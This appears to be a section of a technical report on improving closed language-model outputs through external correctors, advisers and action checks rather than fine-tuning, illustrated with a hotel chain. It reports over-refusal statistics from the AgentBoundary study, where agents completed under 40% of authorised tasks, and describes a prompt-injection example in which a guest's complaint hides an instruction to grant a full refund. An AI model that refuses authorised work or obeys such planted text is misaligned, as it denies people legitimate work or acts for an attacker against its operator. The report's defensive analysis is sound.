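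Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the first answer is right. If that share is $p$, chain-of-verification changes accuracy by

$$0.408\,(1-p) - 0.075\,p$$

This is positive only when $p$ is below about 84%. A generator that starts at 60% would rise to about 72%, while one that starts at 95% would fall to about 90%. With RARR, the break-even point is about 91%. The two rates probably change with the difficulty of the questions, so a customer should measure them on its own prompts.

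Outside information makes revision safer. Tie and colleagues tested a revision method called Reflexion on six datasets. Without tools, it lowered average scores by 10 to 19 points on five of them. With tools such as search, it raised scores on all six. In the hotel example, asking the model to check its draft against the maintenance calendar is therefore more promising than asking it to check the draft again. DeepSeek-V3, which the study classes as a reasoning model, gained little from revision because its first answers were already good. Today's strongest models also check their work before answering, so they probably gain little from revision too.

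The criticism can come from another model instead. Zhang and colleagues had a judge model select one to three faults from a fixed list of eight and then write feedback, which the generator used to revise its answer once. Scores rose in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. The better of the two judges produced the larger gain every time. As before, the judge had the grading criteria when it selected the faults.

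### Training a model to write the advice

A customer who can't put a preference into words can train a small model to do it. In an early example, *Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (2023) used human preferences to train a model that rewrites the user's prompt before the closed generator receives it. The paper reported that win rates against the unassisted models rose by 22% for ChatGPT and 10% for GPT-4.

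Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, introduced Advisor Models, which write separate advice for each query. They mostly used open models with about 7 billion weights as advisers. Training repeats four steps:

1. The adviser reads a query and writes several different pieces of advice, typically eight.
2. The closed generator answers the query once with each piece of advice in its prompt.
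3. A program or a judge model scores the answers.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the advice that led to above-average scores more likely.

The generator's weights never enter the calculation, because training changes only the adviser and needs only a score for each finished answer. It does need many answers, however. With 200 queries, 20 passes through them and eight pieces of advice each time, the generator has to answer 32,000 times, which Asawa and colleagues estimate would cost thousands of dollars with a leading model. They therefore trained the advisers with cheap generators and then attached them to expensive ones:

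| Task and measure | Generator in training | Generator in the test | Alone | With adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculations, accuracy | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.2 | 67.2% | 85.6% |
| Software repairs, steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | 26.3 |
| Software repairs, steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Translation, similarity to a human version | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
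| Translation, similarity to a human version | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2 | 45.1 |
| Reviews of the preferred length, score out of 1 | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.84 |

Two of the paper's headline results need explaining. The 27.4% improvement on taxes is relative. Accuracy rose by 18.4 percentage points, on only 25 test problems. The abstract reports 24.6% fewer steps for Gemini 3 Pro, but that figure matches the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which went from 19.1 steps to 14.4. Gemini 3 Pro took 17% fewer steps and solved as many problems as before, all of them from a single software library.

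The transfers show that a customer can keep an adviser when switching generators, even to one from another company. But the gain can shrink if the new generator already has the knowledge the adviser supplies. On translation from Kalamang, a language with very few written sources, the adviser raised GPT-4o mini's score from 33.1 to 45.8 but added only 1.6 points to GPT-5's. On ordinary mathematics problems, an adviser trained for that purpose didn't significantly improve even GPT-4o mini.

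The personalisation experiments are closest to the hotel's problem. Each simulated user had a hidden preference about the length or reading level of a review, or about how to explain a mathematics solution. GPT-5 scored 85–100% of the possible reward with advisers, compared with 40–60% with a fixed prompt chosen by automated search. For example, one adviser learned that a user called Matei wanted reviews of about ten words.

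However, these preferences were easy to state, and automatic scorers measured them consistently. Asawa and colleagues also tried listing every user's preference in the prompt, but the adviser did better than this with GPT-4o mini. A hotel chain that already knew its managers' preferences could simply insert only the relevant one. Advisers are more useful when nobody knows the preferences and only scores are available. If the manager has only preference pairs, the chain must first train a scorer on them, and the adviser may then learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

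An adviser leaves the final wording to the closed generator, which is an advantage if the generator is much stronger than the adviser. But the generator may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. On the tax problems, an untrained adviser lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 64.8% to 52.0%, and training the adviser raised it to 76.8%. In that experiment, the generator wrote a draft and revised it after reading the advice, so each answer took two calls.

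A customer can combine advice with best-of-$N$, but should then choose a prompt that suits $N$, as *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) argues. Suppose one prompt always produces drafts that score 6 out of 10, while another produces a 9 one time in five and a 4 otherwise. The first is better for a single draft, because the second averages 5. If a perfect scorer picks the best of eight drafts, the second is better, averaging about 8.2.

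### A fair comparison at equal cost

None of these studies compares best-of-two, an adviser and a transformation on the same prompts at the same cost. A customer could do so fairly cheaply. Suppose the chain of 40 hotels expects to send 100,000 replies before it next replaces its generator. Assume that a draft from the closed generator costs 1 cent, and that running a small model or comparing two drafts costs 0.2 cents. Best-of-two then costs \$1,200 more than the unchanged generator. The other two methods need only one draft per reply, so at the same total cost each has \$1,000 left for training:

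| System | Closed generator | Small model or comparison | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged generator | \$1,000 | 0 | 0 | \$1,000 |
| Best-of-two | \$2,000 | \$200 | 0 | \$2,200 |
| Adviser | \$1,000 | \$200 | \$1,000 | \$2,200 |
| Transformation | \$1,000 | \$200 | \$1,000 | \$2,200 |

The transformation's budget might include \$200 for computing and \$800 for 32 hours of staff time, enough to edit 960 drafts at two minutes each. The adviser's budget would have to cover producing the generator's answers during training and scoring them.

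All four systems should start from the best prompt the chain can write by hand and answer the same 400 complaints, none of which appeared in training. A judge then compares each system's reply with a fresh draft from the unchanged generator. The judge sees each pair in both orders and isn't told which system wrote which reply. It must not be the model that chose between the two drafts or supplied the adviser's rewards. Hotel staff should also judge about 100 of the pairs, to check whether the judge's choices match theirs.

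Perfect best-of-two selection would win about 67% of the time if there were no ties. If a real judge captured the same shares of the possible improvement as in Landesberg's test, best-of-two would win about 60% of the time when the judge compared replies directly, but only 53.5% when it scored them separately. With 400 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 points, so the second result would be hard to distinguish from no improvement. To decide between two systems with similar win rates, the chain should compare their replies directly.

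The win rate can miss factual errors, so the chain needs a separate check. Before the test, staff could list three facts that each reply must get right, such as the day of the plumber's visit, the room number and the amount of any refund. They would then count how many of the 1,200 facts each system gets right. For the transformation, they should also count the facts that were right in the draft but wrong in the rewrite. If a rewrite makes each fact wrong with a probability of 2%, independently of the others, about 6% of replies will contain a new error. The chain should decide in advance how many such errors it will accept, whatever the win rate.

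At these prices, a trained system saves 1 cent per reply compared with best-of-two, so it takes 100,000 replies to recover \$1,000 of training. A hotel with five complaints a week sends 260 replies a year, so best-of-two would cost it only about \$3 more a year. The hotel should train a model only if choosing and prompting both fail to produce good replies.

| Situation | What to try first |
|---|---|
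| The customer can state the preference | A better prompt |
| Some drafts are already good, and there are few replies to send | Best-of-$N$ with a small $N$ |
| The drafts contain errors that outside information would reveal | Revision by the generator, with that information |
| The generator needs different guidance for each query, and reliable scores are available | An adviser |
| Most drafts share a fault that prompting doesn't fix, and staff can edit examples | A transformation |
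| The customer can't change the prompt or request another draft | A transformation |

The last situation arises when the text comes from someone else's product. If the hotel's booking system writes replies with a built-in generator, the manager may see only one finished draft, which they can edit by hand or train a model to edit.

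## What can fine-tuning do that an external transformation cannot?

Fine-tuning changes how a generator arrives at an answer, while an external transformation only changes the finished answer. A transformation therefore can't recover a fact the answer leaves out or undo an action the generator has already taken. It also adds computation to every request, and it may stop working when the provider updates the generator.

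### Facts missing from the draft

Suppose 20 guests ask the hotel factual questions, such as which plug adapter to bring, and each question has four plausible answers. The closed generator's weights contain all 20 right answers, but its drafts only advise guests to check before they travel. The drafts give no clue to the right answers, so a transformation with no knowledge of its own has to guess and gets about 5 right. One that has learned 8 of the answers and guesses the rest gets about 11. Fine-tuning the generator to answer directly could in principle yield all 20.

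This follows from a theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality. For a given prompt $x$, let $Z$ be the right answer and $Y$ the draft:

$$I\big(Z;\, f(x, Y)\big) \;\le\; I(Z;\, Y)$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. An evasive draft contains 0 nats of information about the answer, while identifying one of four equally likely answers requires $\ln 4$, or about 1.39 nats. The inequality assumes that $f$ contains no information about $Z$. A corrector with relevant knowledge can do better, but only as far as its own ability allows.

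Aligner's results on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions about common misconceptions, fit this pattern. Ji and colleagues found that bigger correctors helped the weak Alpaca-7B more, with gains of 10.0, 11.8 and 16.9 points for the 2B, 7B and 13B versions. None helped GPT-4, whose score fell by 0.5, 1.2 and 0.2 points. These losses are small enough to be chance, but the results show no sign that the correctors added facts GPT-4 lacked.

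Current generators often fail to state facts that their weights contain. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it, and as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it, two of which asked for the fact in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning before they answered. *Inside-Out* (2025) also found this gap in three models, where scores computed from the network's internals ranked answers more accurately than scores based on what the models express, by an average of 40% in relative terms.

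Customers can recover some of these facts without access to the weights. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, models that used thinking recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they couldn't recall directly, and many closed services let the customer turn thinking on. The hotel could also send the generator a more specific question, which would take a second call. Calderon and colleagues suggest that further training could fix failed recall, but they didn't test this, so we don't know how much fine-tuning would help.

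### Hidden reasoning and actions

Fine-tuning changes the weights that produce every token, including reasoning that the provider doesn't show to customers. Suppose a customer asks for a room plan for a wedding party of 60, and the hidden reasoning leaves out that one guest uses a wheelchair. The plan then puts that guest on the fourth floor of a building without a lift. A corrector that detects the error has to move the guest and everyone else the move affects, which may mean solving much of the problem again. Fine-tuning on plans that handle wheelchair access correctly can make the generator more likely to account for it while reasoning.

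The problem is worse for agents, in which a generator chooses actions, such as searching a database or making a payment, and then receives the results. If the hotel's agent refunds a guest €400 and then writes to tell them, a corrector can make the message warmer, but the hotel has already paid the money. If the corrector deletes the mention of a refund because the hotel doesn't offer refunds, the message becomes misleading.

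#### Checking each action before it runs

An agent's owner can intercept each action before it runs. The simplest check is a fixed rule, such as requiring a manager's approval for any refund above €100. Such rules take almost no time to run. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) reports averages of 0.11 to 0.26 milliseconds for its checks on tool calls and stored memory. But the refund rule would allow a €90 refund without checking whether it was deserved.

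A trained model can take the context into account. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *Safety Sentry*, trained a small model to choose between running an action, asking the user and refusing. It refuses whenever refusal is the most probable choice. Otherwise it compares the probabilities of running and asking:

$$q = \frac{p_{\text{run}}}{p_{\text{run}} + p_{\text{ask}}}$$

The action runs if $q$ reaches a threshold that the owner sets. If the model assigns a 54% probability to running a refund, 36% to asking about it and 10% to refusing it, $q$ is 0.6. The refund runs at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.8 the manager has to confirm it. A higher threshold catches more mistakes, but people who have to confirm too many harmless actions may start approving everything. Without special training, most models in the study strongly favored either running actions or asking first. DeepSeek-V3 asked about only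 3.7% of the actions that should have run, but ran more than 57% of those it should have asked about.

These checks add up over a long task. The table shows what they would add to a 40-action task, which would take 150 seconds at Safety Sentry's average of 3.75 seconds per step. The comparison is rough because the measurements come from different systems.

| Check | Time per action | Time for 40 actions |
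|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Up to 0.26 milliseconds | 0.01 seconds |
| A bare verdict of safe or unsafe | 0.15 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Safety Sentry | 1.57 seconds | 63 seconds |

Companies already use such checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a classifier that reviews each tool call its coding agent makes in auto mode, looking for destructive actions such as mass deletion of files. The classifier uses a few extra tokens per call. Customers can also build their own checks. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a prototype by an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, that sent every pending action to a small model, which approved about 90% of them and passed the rest to a person.

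#### Rewriting the agent's reasoning

A check can stop a bad action but can't make the agent propose a good one. An external model can sometimes do this by rewriting the reasoning that comes before the action. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced Thought-Aligner in *Think Twice Before You Act*. It corrects an agent's written thought and returns it to the unchanged agent. They report that the version with 1.5 billion weights adds less than 0.1 seconds of delay, and that the method improves safety by 23% and helpfulness by 5%.

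Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, trained a 14B model to do the same job with a second aim, which was to stop agents from refusing work they have permission to do. Their test has 1,000 groups of four related tasks. One task in each group looks risky but is authorised, and another looks routine but requires a forbidden action. They compared their rewriter with Thought-Aligner and with GuardAgent, which writes a program to check the agent's actions:

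| Set-up | GPT-5.5, authorised tasks completed | GPT-5.5, forbidden tasks handled safely | Gemini 3.5 Flash, authorised tasks completed | Gemini 3.5 Flash, forbidden tasks handled safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 28.7% | 99.5% | 36.6% | 91.2% |
| With GuardAgent | 18.2% | 99.9% | 36.4% | 98.9% |
| With an untrained rewriter | 46.7% | 87.6% | 56.4% | 89.7% |
| With Thought-Aligner | 32.6% | 99.7% | 51.6% | 95.2% |
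| With the trained rewriter | 57.8% | 99.5% | 58.9% | 95.9% |

GuardAgent made both agents safer but didn't help either finish more authorised work, and GPT-5.5 finished less. The trained rewriter doubled GPT-5.5's completion rate without letting more forbidden actions through. Across ten agents, it raised completion of authorised tasks by an average of 18.2 points and safety on forbidden tasks by an average of 5.4 points. Its training data used different tasks from the test but followed the same design, so part of its lead over the other methods may come from familiarity with that design.

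The rewriter also lowered GPT-5.5's overall safety score on the four kinds of task from 99.4% to 95.5%. Since its score on the disguised forbidden tasks didn't change, its scores on the other three kinds must have fallen by about 5 points on average. This may be because the rewriter sometimes encourages the agent too much to get on with its work.

This method works only if the agent writes its reasoning where the customer can edit it. A customer can't rewrite reasoning that the provider hides, or intercept an action that the provider's own servers carry out.

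### The original generator is still there

An external transformation affects only the outputs that pass through it. If a receptionist opens the same closed model in a browser, the replies will still contain lectures to guests about boilers. The hotel can reduce this risk by keeping its access key on one server that applies the transformation to every reply, but it can't stop staff from using private accounts.

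Fine-tuning by a customer, like an external transformation, leaves the original model available to everyone, because it creates a separate copy. Only the provider can change what all users receive. This matters little for the tone of a hotel's replies but a great deal for preventing misuse, because someone who wants dangerous instructions will avoid the customer's transformation. A provider could stop users from bypassing a corrector by running it on its own servers, but the protection would disappear if somebody stole the generator's weights.

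The transformation also gives attackers a new target. The review *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) warns of this risk in systems that move memory, skills and rules outside the model. For example, a guest could hide an instruction in a complaint telling any program that reads it to offer a full refund. The small corrector, which also reads the complaint, may follow the instruction even if a strong generator ignores it.

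### When the provider updates the generator

A fine-tuned copy normally stays the same until the provider shuts it down. An external transformation can stop working sooner, because any update to the generator changes the drafts the transformation receives and can create a new source mismatch. In the RAM retest of Aligner, correctors made strong generators' answers worse, which shows how harmful such a mismatch might be.

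OpenAI replaces models fairly often. It will shut down the 7 August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, after 16 months, and the 17 March 2026 version of GPT-5.4 nano on 1 April 2027, after about 12 months. Preview models may disappear with only two weeks' notice. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on the old and new models and compare the outputs, latency and cost before switching. A customer with a transformation should also make this comparison after the rewriting step.

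The customer can also watch for unannounced changes. The hotel chain could save 400 drafts from the time of training, then resend the same prompts each month and compare simple features such as length. If 20% of the old drafts open with an apology and 30% of the new ones do, the 10-point difference has a standard error of about 3 points, so it is unlikely to be chance. To catch changes in features it isn't measuring, the chain could train a small classifier to tell old drafts from new ones. If nothing has changed, the classifier will be right about half the time on drafts it hasn't seen. With 200 such drafts the standard error is 3.5 points, so an accuracy of 60% would be a clear warning.

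A change in the drafts isn't in itself a reason to retrain, because the transformation may still improve them. The chain should have a judge compare 100 new drafts with their rewrites, and staff should check the rewrites for new factual errors. Suppose the rewrites won 70% of 400 comparisons at the start:

| Result with the new drafts | What to do |
|---|---|
| Rewrites still win about 70% | Keep the transformation |
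| Rewrites win about 55% | Collect new edits and retrain |
| Rewrites win less than half, or contain more errors | Switch the transformation off until it has been retrained |
| New drafts are good enough with a better prompt | Retire the transformation |

To retrain the corrector, staff need to edit drafts from the new generator. The chain can start from the existing corrector instead of an untrained model and reuse some of the old edits, since the hotels' tastes haven't changed. That will probably take fewer new edits than the first training did, but nobody seems to have measured how many.

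### Training costs and running costs

Ji and colleagues state that for a 70B generator, DPO needs 11.25 times the training resources of the 7B Aligner, and RLHF 22.5 times. They estimated these figures from model sizes rather than measuring resource use. For a 7B generator, their ratios are only 1.125 and 2.25, so nearly all of the saving comes from training a smaller model. The estimates also leave out the resources needed to produce the corrections. Fine-tuning only a small adapter would narrow the gap further.

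*Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* claims that training RAM, which corrects an answer token by token, is 13.33 times as efficient as DPO, but the paper's own figures give a ratio of about 10.7. The paper counts one forward pass of an 8B generator (processing one example) as 1 unit and one backward pass (computing the gradients) as 2 units. DPO on the 8B generator takes 8 units per preference pair, while training RAM's 1B model takes 0.75.

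Against this saving, the customer has to run an extra model for every reply. Fine-tuning becomes cheaper overall once the number of replies exceeds

$$N = \frac{\text{extra cost of training the generator}}{\text{extra cost of each transformed reply}}$$

In the RAM paper's compute units, training the small model saves 7.25 per pair, and running it adds about 0.125 per reply. The saving from one pair therefore offsets the compute added by 58 replies, and the saving from the study's 169,000 pairs offsets about 9.8 million. A corrector of the same size also has to read the draft, which roughly doubles the compute added per reply and halves the break-even point to 4.9 million replies. The real number is probably lower, because generating text one token at a time uses hardware less efficiently than training does.

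In the earlier hotel chain example, the transformation costs \$200 to train and 0.2 cents to run on each reply. If fine-tuning costs 10.7 times as much to train, it costs about \$1,930 more, and the transformation is cheaper for up to about 970,000 replies. The chain expects to send only 100,000 before it replaces its generator, so it should save money with the transformation. A chatbot that sends a million replies a day would pass the break-even point within a day. If the transformation keeps working through three successive generators, each of which would need its own fine-tuning, the break-even point rises to about 3.1 million replies.

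The calculation assumes that a tuned copy costs no more to run than the original. If the provider charges 0.1 cents more per reply for the copy, the break-even point doubles.

Sometimes the customer can offset the cost of the extra model by using a smaller generator. Ji and colleagues found that Llama2-7B-Chat with the 7B Aligner did better than Llama2-13B-Chat, and that Llama2-13B-Chat with the 13B Aligner did slightly worse than Llama2-70B-Chat. The second combination has 26 billion weights in total, compared with 70 billion for the larger model. However, these comparisons used the same sets of harmful questions as the main tests, so they don't show that a small model with a corrector can match a large one on ordinary work.

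#### Waiting for the first word

A corrector usually needs the whole draft before it can start. Suppose the generator writes 100 tokens per second and the user would normally see the first word after half a second. With a corrector, the user has to wait 3.5 seconds for a 300-token draft to finish, and then for the corrector to read it and start writing. Ji and colleagues found that Aligner takes about as long as a Llama 2 chat model of the same size, and they suggest using smaller correctors and correcting in segments to save time.

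RAM avoids most of this delay, but most closed services don't provide the access it needs. The delay hardly matters for emails to hotel guests, but it could rule out a corrector for an assistant that answers the phone.

### What fine-tuning can damage

All of a generator's abilities depend on the same weights, so training it for one purpose can make it worse at another. *Thought Manipulation* (2025) reports that fine-tuning reasoning models to make them more efficient lowered their safety against jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's restrictions, by 7% on average. Supplying the reasoning from another model raised safety by 10%. But leaving the reasoning empty or cutting it in half also improved safety, so the outside reasoning may not be the cause. These methods also weren't designed to match people's preferences.

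A model fine-tuned on complaints may also start apologising in booking confirmations, unless the hotel sends those requests to the base model. A transformation can damage answers too, but the hotel can then use the original draft.

Fine-tuning can also push a model too far towards whatever its training rewards. Ji and colleagues explain that this can get worse over several rounds of RLHF, because the reward model was trained on older answers and becomes less reliable as the generator's answers change. The generator may then learn to write longer responses whether or not they are safe.

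A badly designed loss can have a similar effect without a reward model. Han and colleagues show this for a simplified version of FlowDPO, which adapts DPO to image generators that use flows. The simplified version's loss is the network's error on winners minus its error on losers. If the error on winners stays at 2 while the error on losers grows from 3 to 300, the loss falls from −1 to −298, even though the network is no better at producing winners. FlowCPO adds the two errors, so its loss can't fall below zero. Preference Flow Matching's loss can't fall below zero either, but the method did only about as well as DPO in the robot tests.

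Fine-tuning also has to start again with each new base model, and the customer then has to repeat every test of quality and safety.

### Training on corrected outputs

A customer who can tune some model can combine the two approaches, using a corrector to produce training data. Ji and colleagues describe the following cycle:

1. The model answers a question.
2. The corrector improves the answer.
3. The original and corrected answers form a preference pair, with the correction as the winner.
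4. RLHF or DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the cycle starts again with the tuned model.

Each round uses the model's latest answers, so the pairs stay close to what it currently writes. This should make a reward model trained on them more reliable. Once training ends, the tuned model can work without the corrector, which avoids the extra computation and delay.

Ji and colleagues tried three rounds on Alpaca2-7B, a small model based on Llama 2. They trained three correctors on successive sets of preference data and used them to make new preference pairs. They report that the model became safer and that its helpfulness rose in every round, while ordinary RLHF and DPO on the original data improved only helpfulness. They show the results only as a graph. The corrected pairs differed from the original ones in who wrote the losing answers and in how good the winning answers were, so the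 experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

A separate experiment compared ways of training on corrected answers. The table gives the change in helpfulness and harmlessness, averaged over two sets of harmful questions.

| Model and training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, supervised | +14.0 | +63.7 |
| Alpaca-7B, RLHF | −38.9 | +62.6 |
| Alpaca-7B, DPO | −51.3 | +57.1 |
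| Alpaca2-13B, supervised | +28.4 | +59.6 |
| Alpaca2-13B, RLHF | +21.6 | +43.9 |
| Alpaca2-13B, DPO | −9.6 | +68.4 |
| Alpaca2-70B, supervised | +8.2 | +61.6 |

Supervised fine-tuning made the answers of all three models safer and more helpful. RLHF and DPO always made the answers safer but often less helpful, which Ji and colleagues attribute to cautious answers with little content. A likely reason is that the corrections mostly removed harmful content. RLHF and DPO reward the difference between the original and corrected answers and can exaggerate it, whereas supervised fine-tuning only copies the correction.

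The results also show that a corrector can help train a model larger than itself. The 13B model improved by learning from the 7B Aligner's corrections, and could still use its own knowledge to answer new questions. Training on corrections partly avoids the information limit because the model doesn't have to recover that knowledge from a finished draft. But the corrector's mistakes also become training data. If 2% of the rewrites contain a wrong date, the model may become less accurate about dates.

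The hotel chain could start with a corrector on its closed generator and save every rewrite that staff send unedited. After a few thousand replies, it could use supervised fine-tuning to train an open-weight model on these examples, or a closed one whose provider offers it, if the generator's terms allow this. It would then compare the tuned model with the original generator and corrector on complaints that neither system had seen in training. If the tuned model does at least as well, the chain can stop running the corrector and keep it for the next time it has to change generators.
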